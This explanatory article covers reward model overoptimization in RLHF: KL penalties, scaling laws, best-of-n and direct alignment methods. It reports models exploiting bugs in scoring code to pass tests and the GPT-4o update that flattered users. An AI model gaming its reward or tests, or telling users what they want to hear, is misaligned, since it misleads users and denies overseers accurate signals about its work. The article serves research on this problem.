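# Reward model overoptimization in RLHF: KL penalties, scaling laws and ensembles

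## Reward models and how "reward hacking" came to include exploiting them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on tasks where people can recognize a good answer but cannot write a formula for one. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict which response people prefer. Further training then pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers have used RLHF for summarization, question answering and general-purpose assistants. Because the reward model makes errors, training against it for long enough causes the language model to drift toward responses that the reward model overrates, and the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. This is the best-known failure of RLHF and is called overoptimization. Many researchers also call it reward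 hacking, an older and much broader term.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

A clear example of the whole sequence comes from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained models at OpenAI to summarize posts from the website Reddit. They began with a model pretrained to predict text and fine-tuned it on posts paired with the summaries that the posters themselves had written. This supervised fine-tuning produces the initial policy. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning word for whatever selects an action. For a language model it means the probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt.)

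Hired labelers then read a post with two summaries and picked the better one, about 65,000 times in all. The preference for comparisons over absolute scores goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who found that people give more consistent answers when comparing than when scoring. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to video games and simulated robots. Comparison labels are still noisy. On a subset of the summary comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

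To make the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took the fine-tuned language model and added an output layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. Training minimizes the pairwise logistic loss:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here y_w is the response the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, the average runs over all the comparisons, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response: 50% for a difference of 0, 73% for 1, and 88% for 2. The loss on a comparison is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings use the same idea. Because the loss depends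 only on differences, adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change it, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

The last step is optimization. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores each finished response, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Best-of-n draws n responses from the policy and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the parameters. In both methods, the score is a proxy reward because it stands in for the judgments of people, who will never read most of these responses.

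Both methods shift the distribution of responses away from the initial policy's, and the customary measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a response that the new policy produces, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the initial policy, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of that quantity over the new policy's responses:

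$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Identical policies have a divergence of 0. If a new policy kept only the better half of the initial policy's responses, in their old proportions, each remaining response would become twice as likely and the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.7 nats. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for the best of 16 and about 6 for the best of 1,000. PPO has no such formula, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. Many PPO runs also subtract a multiple λ of the log ratio between the new and initial policies' probabilities from the reward.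 This KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the initial one.

### Why the score stops tracking quality

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons to distrust a reward model when a policy is optimized against it: its capacity is limited, and it is trained on a small number of comparisons from "a relatively narrow distribution of summaries". An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), trained reward models on between 5,000 and 60,000 human comparisons but then ran PPO for 2 million responses.

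Scarce data matters more because the policy's responses change during optimization. A reward model trained on a modest sample can do well when new responses resemble those it was trained on, as they do at the start. But every PPO update changes what the policy writes, and it eventually produces kinds of responses that were rare or absent in the comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues call this a "large distributional shift", and they penalized KL divergence partly to keep the policy where the reward model is valid.

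Length is the standard example. If the longer response was always the better one in the comparisons people made, the reward model may extrapolate that longer is better without limit. Gao and colleagues mention having seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Stiennon and colleagues measured the bias directly by having labelers improve summaries with small edits, then testing whether the larger of their two reward models preferred the improved version. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. That error is tolerable on ordinary summaries, but optimization consistently favors padding because it raises the score on almost any prompt.

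There is also a selection effect, which occurs even if the kind of response doesn't change. A reward model overrates some responses and underrates others, and optimization makes the overrated ones more common and the underrated ones rarer. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a reward model will be reliable under optimization. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy on such data rated the responses of optimized policies differently.

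The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also gives the economist Charles Goodhart's own version, that a statistical pattern observed in the past tends to break down when people start using it for control. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may earn high rewards from the proxy reward model even on prompts it wasn't trained on. Testing the policy on new prompts can therefore expose the problem only if something other than that reward model scores the responses.

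### How the name spread

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the paper that later authors cite for "reward hacking", applied the term to any objective function that an agent can maximize through some easy trick that defeats the designer's purpose. Its running example was an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and so shuts its eyes. Most of its examples similarly involve an agent that satisfies the letter of a rule somebody wrote. But the paper also listed learned rewards as a cause, warning that a reward function learned over many dimensions might be open to hacking if it had "pathologically high values" along even one of them. The original definition therefore already included the exploitation of reward models, as a predicted problem.

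The next year, Christiano and colleagues provided evidence of an agent "exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward function". When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

OpenAI's announcement of the same research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), gives a more famous example. A robot meant to grasp objects instead placed its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the image, which helped the evaluators judge depth. This failure differs from the one in Pong, though people often cite it as a case of reward model exploitation. The Pong reward model had captured only part of the true reward, whereas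 the robot's trick fooled the human evaluators, so even a reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would have rewarded it. Gao and colleagues treat this mismatch between the labels and what people intend as a separate source of overoptimization, and their measurements exclude it.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) applied the term "reward hacking" to learned reward models. They took reward models from successful training runs on nine Atari games, froze them, and trained new agents from scratch against them. Using a finished reward model did not help significantly in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the results were much worse than with a reward model that kept learning alongside the agent, as predicted reward rose dramatically while the true game score collapsed. They found persistent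 reward hacking only with frozen reward models. They kept the broad meaning of the term, noting that agents exploit hard-coded reward functions in the same way.

Work on language models added a second term, "over-optimization". Stiennon and colleagues used it when their labelers' approval of the summaries first rose and then fell as training against the reward model went further. They also applied it to ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by its overlap with a reference text, so this term too was not originally confined to learned rewards. In 2022, Gao and colleagues defined overoptimization more narrowly, as optimizing so far against a static learned model that the true objective suffers. They treated it as a special case of specification gaming, "also known as reward hacking". A year later, Eisenstein and colleagues listed reward hacking, reward gaming and reward over-optimization as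 names for one phenomenon, a policy's exploitation of reward model errors, which Gao and colleagues had treated as only one kind of reward hacking.

### Cheating on tests under the same name

Use of the term has since widened again. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concerns models that reached impossibly high scores on the evaluator's tasks by exploiting bugs in its scoring code or by subverting the task setup. The scorer in these cases is a program, and no reward model need be involved. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a 2026 paper that applies theories from criminology to AI models, discusses both Gao and colleagues' work and ImpossibleBench under the heading of reward hacking. ImpossibleBench is a benchmark that gives coding agents software tests that contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass them all only by breaking a rule. MIRI's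 *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) covers both METR's findings and a reward model error that OpenAI described in April 2026. The reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models trained on it learned to mention them.

There are some reasons to use "reward hacking" for exploiting either a test suite or a reward model. Amodei and colleagues argued that wrong objectives have general causes and deserve study as a class, and Goodhart's law applies to both kinds of signal. The two are also hard to separate in practice, since a developer can train one model on both.

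Using "reward hacking" for exploits of both test suites and reward models obscures differences that affect how to fix a training run. A flaw in a test suite exists from the start, and an engineer can find the faulty line and repair it. A reward model's error is a bad estimate in a region where nobody collected comparisons. It can't be traced to a line of code, and correcting it generally takes new data from that region. Remedies also don't transfer well between the two. Combining several reward models may help if their errors differ, but duplicating a test that accepts a hard-coded answer doesn't help, because every copy will accept it.

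Overoptimization is also harder to detect than a rigged test, which a reviewer can often recognize in a single transcript. An overoptimized policy may write responses that each look acceptable, if a little long, and the decline shows only when a separate judge compares many of them with the output of an earlier version. The two behaviors also differ as evidence of what a model knows. For rigged tests and similar hacks, METR reports that the models it tested showed awareness that users would not want this kind of cheating, and disavowed it when asked. Overlong answers from a policy trained on a length-biased reward model are not evidence of similar awareness, because a policy can "exploit" a reward model, in the technical sense, without knowing that the reward model exists.

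### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most prominent case in a deployed model involves sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

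OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes reinforcement learning against several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. OpenAI also lists changes to memory and fresher data as possible contributors, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

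Most of the checks before release failed to reveal the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model anyway.

Lambert presents the episode in a chapter on over-optimization, which the book defines loosely as a training metric ending up mismatched with the final evaluations of interest. The episode fits that definition, and it also fits Amodei and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. It is harder to say whether it was overoptimization in the narrower sense, where the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality first improves and then falls, because OpenAI published neither curve. In its shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which concerns the choice of target.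 Less training on the same mixture of signals might have produced a good model or only a less sycophantic one.

The favorable user test suggests, if anything, that the ratings signal was a fair guide to what users would approve of in the moment. In that respect, the case looks more like the robot hand than Pong. The fault seems to lie in the human judgments themselves, so a more accurate predictor of thumbs-up ratings would not have helped. To settle the question, OpenAI would have needed to score successive versions from the training run for sycophancy, but its launch process had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

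## Measuring overoptimization: the scaling laws of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

To find out whether a training run has passed its peak, researchers have to measure true quality at many points along it. This is expensive with human judges, because neighboring points differ only slightly in quality, so each needs many labels for a precise preference rate, and fitting a formula to the curve takes many points. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges, and several later studies have copied their design.

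### A gold model in place of human judges

The stand-in was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow written instructions. The experiment treated this model's score as the true reward and called it the gold reward. A policy generated pairs of responses to InstructGPT's prompts, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs by marking the higher-scoring response as better. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and held back the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-n, and tracked both scores throughout. They set the KL penalty to zero except in one set of runs that tested its effect.

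They then shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. An average gold score of 1 is therefore an improvement of one standard deviation over the initial policy.

For best-of-n, one large pool of N responses per prompt is enough to trace the whole curve. Sort the pool by proxy score from lowest to highest. If n responses are picked from it at random, the response at rank i wins with probability

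$$P_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

and averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold reward for any n up to N.

The curves are smooth only as averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a muddled description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

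### How far the policy has moved

The horizontal axis of these curves is KL divergence, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes as a measure of how much optimization has taken place. The best-of-n formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, can be derived by assigning every possible response a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy score. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed, and for the best of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the winners, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n.

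The argument assumes that no single response takes up a noticeable stretch of the percentile scale. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also proved that the formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest response is far below 1. Long free-form answers can meet that condition at moderate n, but short factual answers often won't. At n = 60,000, the likeliest response would need a probability far below one in 3.6 billion, and "A sponge" is surely likelier than that. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026),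 which also scores policies with a gold and a proxy reward, accordingly gives the formula as an upper bound on the divergence.

PPO runs have to estimate the KL divergence from samples, and *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares ways to do this. The plain method averages the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities over sampled responses. It is right on average but noisy, and it can give a negative estimate even though the true divergence is never negative. A popular alternative from John Schulman adds the inverse ratio minus 1 to each response's log ratio. The added term averages zero and keeps every response's contribution from going negative, but the variance can become unbounded. Amini and colleagues instead calculate the divergence exactly over all possible next tokens at each position of a sampled response, which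 is also right on average and never noisier than the plain method.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) instead estimated the KL divergence by averaging half the squared log ratio. This estimate is close to the true divergence when the policies are similar, but far above it when they aren't. Their plots of PPO runs stop at an estimated KL of 150. If they applied the formula to whole responses, the true divergence at that point is at most √300, or about 17 nats, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. A KL value from one paper therefore can't be used to predict where a run will peak if its KL is measured differently.

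### The two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote their laws in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n they found

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where R is the gold reward and α and β are coefficients fitted separately for each method. In both, α drives the early gains and β the later decline. The second form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very near the start. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) repairs the slope, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. A power of d in place of the logarithm added a third coefficient, and the best fits made the power so small that the curve was close to the logarithmic one anyway.

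The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β log d − β for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, substituting the solution back into the law gives a peak gold reward of βd.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | βd, with d taken at the peak |
| d where all the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |
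| KL there, relative to the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

(One of the paper's own captions gives α/2β as the maximum gold score for best-of-n. That is the position of the peak, not its height.)

An illustrative best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2 peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gold reward of 1.25. By the formula for n, this takes about 1,400 samples. The peak is very flat, with gold reward staying within 5% of its maximum from about 120 samples to more than 30,000. Losing the whole gain would take around 200 billion samples. For most users of best-of-n, then, the compute needed for sampling would set the limit before overoptimization did much harm.

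An illustrative reinforcement learning curve with α = 1 and β = 0.4 peaks at d = 4.48, or about 20 nats, with a gold reward of about 1.79. Here the 5% band runs from roughly 10 to 36 nats, and the gain is gone at 148. A policy in training can travel that far, because each PPO update starts from where the last one ended. (The coefficients in both examples are invented, so the two curves say nothing about which method is better.)

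The best evidence for the best-of-n law is that Gao and colleagues chose its form after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still held when they ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Their test of the reinforcement learning law was weaker. They fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked the fit on the rest, but they had already seen whole curves when they chose the form.

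### What moves the peak

Larger reward models do better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. Because β appears inside an exponential in the formula for the peak, a small decrease in β can have a large effect. In the illustrative reinforcement learning curve, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises it from 1.79 to 2.24.

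More comparisons also help, though the coefficients followed data size less cleanly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them. Results from Coste and colleagues give a reason not to rely on this, since among five of their reward models that differed only in random seed, the one with the highest held-out loss didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

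Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from better responses, so it gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, even though a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the reward model's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, neither close to that of today's models, so the results are weak evidence about larger policies.

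The same KL divergence can represent different amounts of optimization in different methods, which limits its use for comparing them. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and far more to overoptimize. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n, while under PPO without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways that add KL without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot while adding very little KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO began with a wider gap between the scores and reached a higher gold peak.

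### Reading α and β as two kinds of Goodhart

Why should the curve have this shape? Gao and colleagues turned to a taxonomy of Goodhart's law by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The regressional kind is the familiar selection of overrated responses, here modeled with a proxy that equals the true value plus independent noise. If the gold reward X and the noise Z are independent and normally distributed, a response with proxy score x̂ has an expected gold reward of

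$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the signal's variance, the fraction is 0.8, so four fifths of any gain in proxy score is real. The fraction is always positive, so noise of this kind inflates gains in proxy score but can't make gold reward fall.

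Since gold reward did fall, there must be another cause. Gao and colleagues think it is mainly extremal Goodhart, which covers errors caused by distributional shift. They interpret the proxy score's slope minus α as the regressional effect, and β as mostly the extremal effect. The fall in β with reward model size would then mean that larger reward models are more robust. Gao and colleagues don't expect their results to capture deliberate manipulation of the reward model, because their policies were too weak to attempt it. They warn that the scaling laws may stop holding once policies are capable of it.

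In online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that there is no reason to expect Goodhart effects to separate so neatly into two terms. The authors largely agreed, replying that noise that meets the formula's assumptions can be split off cleanly but the rest is blurry. The objection seems right, and the reinforcement learning law gives further support for it. At d = 1 the logarithm vanishes, so α is just the gold reward at 1 nat. Measuring KL in bits instead would give the same curve a new α with some of the old β mixed into it. A coefficient that depends on the choice of unit can't be a clean measure of one cause. The formula also covers only normal noise or noise confined to a narrow range, so noise with heavier tails could account for some of the decline. These problems don't affect how well the laws describe the curve.

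### How far the laws reach

The gold model stands in for human judges, but it makes mistakes. It scored "a pothole" above "a sponge" as the answer to a riddle about sponges, and the experiment counts that as an improvement. It also shares an architecture and much of its training with the proxies. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to human judges. Stiennon and colleagues' human labelers also saw summaries improve and then get worse as optimization increased, so the general shape is not an artifact of the design, but the coefficients may be. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) starts from human ratings but covers only the early part of the curve, where KL is small.

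A more practical problem is that no comparable law describes the proxy score. It seemed to rise roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly, and extrapolations underestimated the score at high KL for both methods. An ordinary training run produces only the proxy curve without extra measurement, so anyone who wants α and β for their own run still has to collect gold scores.

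Other work has found the same shape. Coste and colleagues reproduced the main trends with openly available models and a different 7-billion-parameter gold model. For best-of-n, they used proxies trained with a quarter of the labels flipped, because without that noise overoptimization was hard to see at the values of n they had the compute to test. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a single peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, as a method such as best-of-n is applied more strongly, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

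Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same overoptimization in methods that have no separate reward model to exploit. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relatives IPO and SLiC train the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred responses more probable, relative to the initial policy, than rejected ones. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven settings of λ. The gold score was the win rate, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the dataset's own. Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew, and with a loose constraint they were often highest after a quarter of one pass through the data.

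A small example from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains one comparison that favors A over B and one that favors B over A. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. It is lowest when the two are equally likely, even if nearly all the probability is on C, which appears in neither comparison.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as their law, and apart from a constant this quadratic is their best-of-n law. Rafailov and colleagues' data therefore support d as the right axis but do not distinguish between the two laws.

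Neither law has a term for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, set out to supply one. In their model every response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain over the initial policy can't exceed

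$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Both limits come from picking the best of many random draws. The expected maximum of N normal values grows like √(2 log N), and a budget of K nats allows about as much selection as choosing among e^K responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. Aouad and colleagues constructed datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the limit, so the square root of min(log M, K) is the right order of growth in their model. Unlike the 2022 laws, the result describes only the best achievable gain, not the decline under further optimization.

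Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they took the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and log M explained 99.0%. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse.

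The square root of log M fits better than log M, but the margin is too small to be strong evidence for it. Across the range Aouad and colleagues tested, the square root of log M is almost a straight line in log M, bending away by about 4% of its total rise. With noisy labels, plain log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy, although with noiseless labels statistical tests favored the square root for both larger proxies. They also increased M by adding prompts, at 300 comparisons each, so their smallest dataset covers 2 prompts and their largest 1,000. Some of the apparent benefit of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts. They picked the best n using the gold score, which a developer can't do, and they used no human labels and trained no policies. For planning, the safer finding is the one both forms share, that each tenfold increase in data improves the best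 achievable result by a modest and roughly constant amount.

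## Choosing a KL penalty and judging what it prevents

Gold reward peaks at some distance from the initial policy and then falls, so an obvious precaution is to put a price on distance. Stiennon and colleagues did this by training their summarization policies on a penalized reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, so λ is the number of reward points subtracted per nat. At λ = 0.05, the penalty lowers the average reward of a policy 20 nats from the initial one by 1 point.

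The idea of a KL penalty came from work led by Natasha Jaques, who used it in 2017 with rewards based on music theory. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) then applied it to chatbots. Staying close to a pretrained model kept the chatbots' language plausible, but they shifted toward the polite, cheerful remarks that people had responded to positively.

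Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty for RLHF, sometimes with a fixed λ. But runs with the same λ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. So for some experiments they chose a target divergence, 10 nats for cheerful story continuations and 6 for vividly descriptive ones. A controller raised λ when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below.

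Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Only the second purpose concerns reward model error. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a policy trained on reward alone does best by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They consider this undesirable even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

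### Human judgments at different penalties

Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies with a range of KL penalty coefficients λ to find out how far they could optimize against an early version of their reward model before the summaries got worse. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, labelers' preference for the policy's summaries rose and then fell, and eventually became anti-correlated with the reward model's predictions.

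The paper includes samples from a policy that had reached a divergence of 250 nats. The summary of a 28-year-old man's post about wanting to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with swearing and "pls". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a work computer reuse much of the same wording, misspellings included. So the policy had lost its variety and moved far from anything in the comparisons, though Stiennon and colleagues note that the samples still convey the rough gist of each post. Their summaries ran to about 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 250 nats is about 5 nats per token, which means a typical token in these samples was more than a hundred times as likely under the optimized policy as under the initial one.

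### The best policy for a given λ

For each λ, one policy maximizes the average penalized reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the penalized reward. For each prompt, the average becomes λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π\*), which is largest when the divergence from π\* is 0. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the initial policy as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the evidence.

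The formula depends only on the ratio r/λ, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. A value of λ copied from another project is therefore a poor guide unless the two reward models' scores have a similar spread. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their rewards to a variance of 1, whereas Stiennon and colleagues fixed only the mean.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The ordinary response has an initial probability of 0.9, and its proxy and gold rewards are both 0. The good response has an initial probability of 0.0999, and both its rewards are 1. The response that exploits the proxy has an initial probability of 0.0001, a proxy reward of 5 and a gold reward of −1.

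| | Ordinary | Good | Exploiting | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| λ = 2 | 84.4% | 15.5% | 0.1% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| λ = 1 | 75.9% | 22.9% | 1.3% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| λ = 0.5 | 23.4% | 19.2% | 57.3% | 3.06 | −0.38 | 4.77 |

As λ decreases, gold reward peaks at about 0.23 near λ = 0.83, then drops to 0.06 by λ = 0.6, below where it started. The fall is abrupt because halving λ squares the factor exp(r/λ). As λ falls from 1 to 0.5, that factor grows from 2.7 to 7.4 for the good response and from 148 to about 22,000 for the exploiting one. The penalty can therefore stop suppressing a rare exploit after only a small decrease in λ.

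Real runs may stop well short of π\*. Ziegler and colleagues used a reward function they knew exactly to estimate the best reward available at each KL divergence. After 2 million continuations, their policies were still far below that reward, though further training closed most of the gap. So the outcome of a run depends on its length as well as on λ.

### Whether the penalty does more than early stopping

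Stopping a run early also limits divergence, without a penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient λ in one set of runs, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger λ made the gold reward level off earlier, but the gold reward at any given divergence stayed the same, so λ changed only where along the gold reward curve a run ended. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold, so they left it out of their other experiments.

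Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each round of updates moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its drift from the initial policy, so their runs at λ = 0 were still constrained. They could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

Later results are more favorable to the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, using GPT-4.1 Nano both to supply the preferences and to judge the results. Even with early stopping based on win rates during training, the 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference responses only 44.2% of the time without a penalty, compared with 52.8% at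 the best λ. The 1.5-billion-parameter model won 21.7% of the time without a penalty and 27.6% at the best λ.

If the penalty only acted as early stopping, these gaps should have been small. Their algorithm was a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. It made one update per batch and so lacked PPO's limit on how far the policy moves on each batch, which may explain the disagreement with Gao and colleagues. The penalized runs also benefited from a search over λ. Coste and colleagues found a small penalty useful alongside an ensemble.

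Even if Gao and colleagues are right, a penalty has a practical advantage because it makes the run settle near some KL divergence instead of passing through it. But choosing the right λ takes the same gold measurements as choosing when to stop.

### Errors that defeat any KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty of any size can fail if the reward model's errors make its scores heavy-tailed. Let R be the proxy reward of a response drawn from the initial policy. Its distribution is heavy-tailed if

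$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx}\,P(R > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

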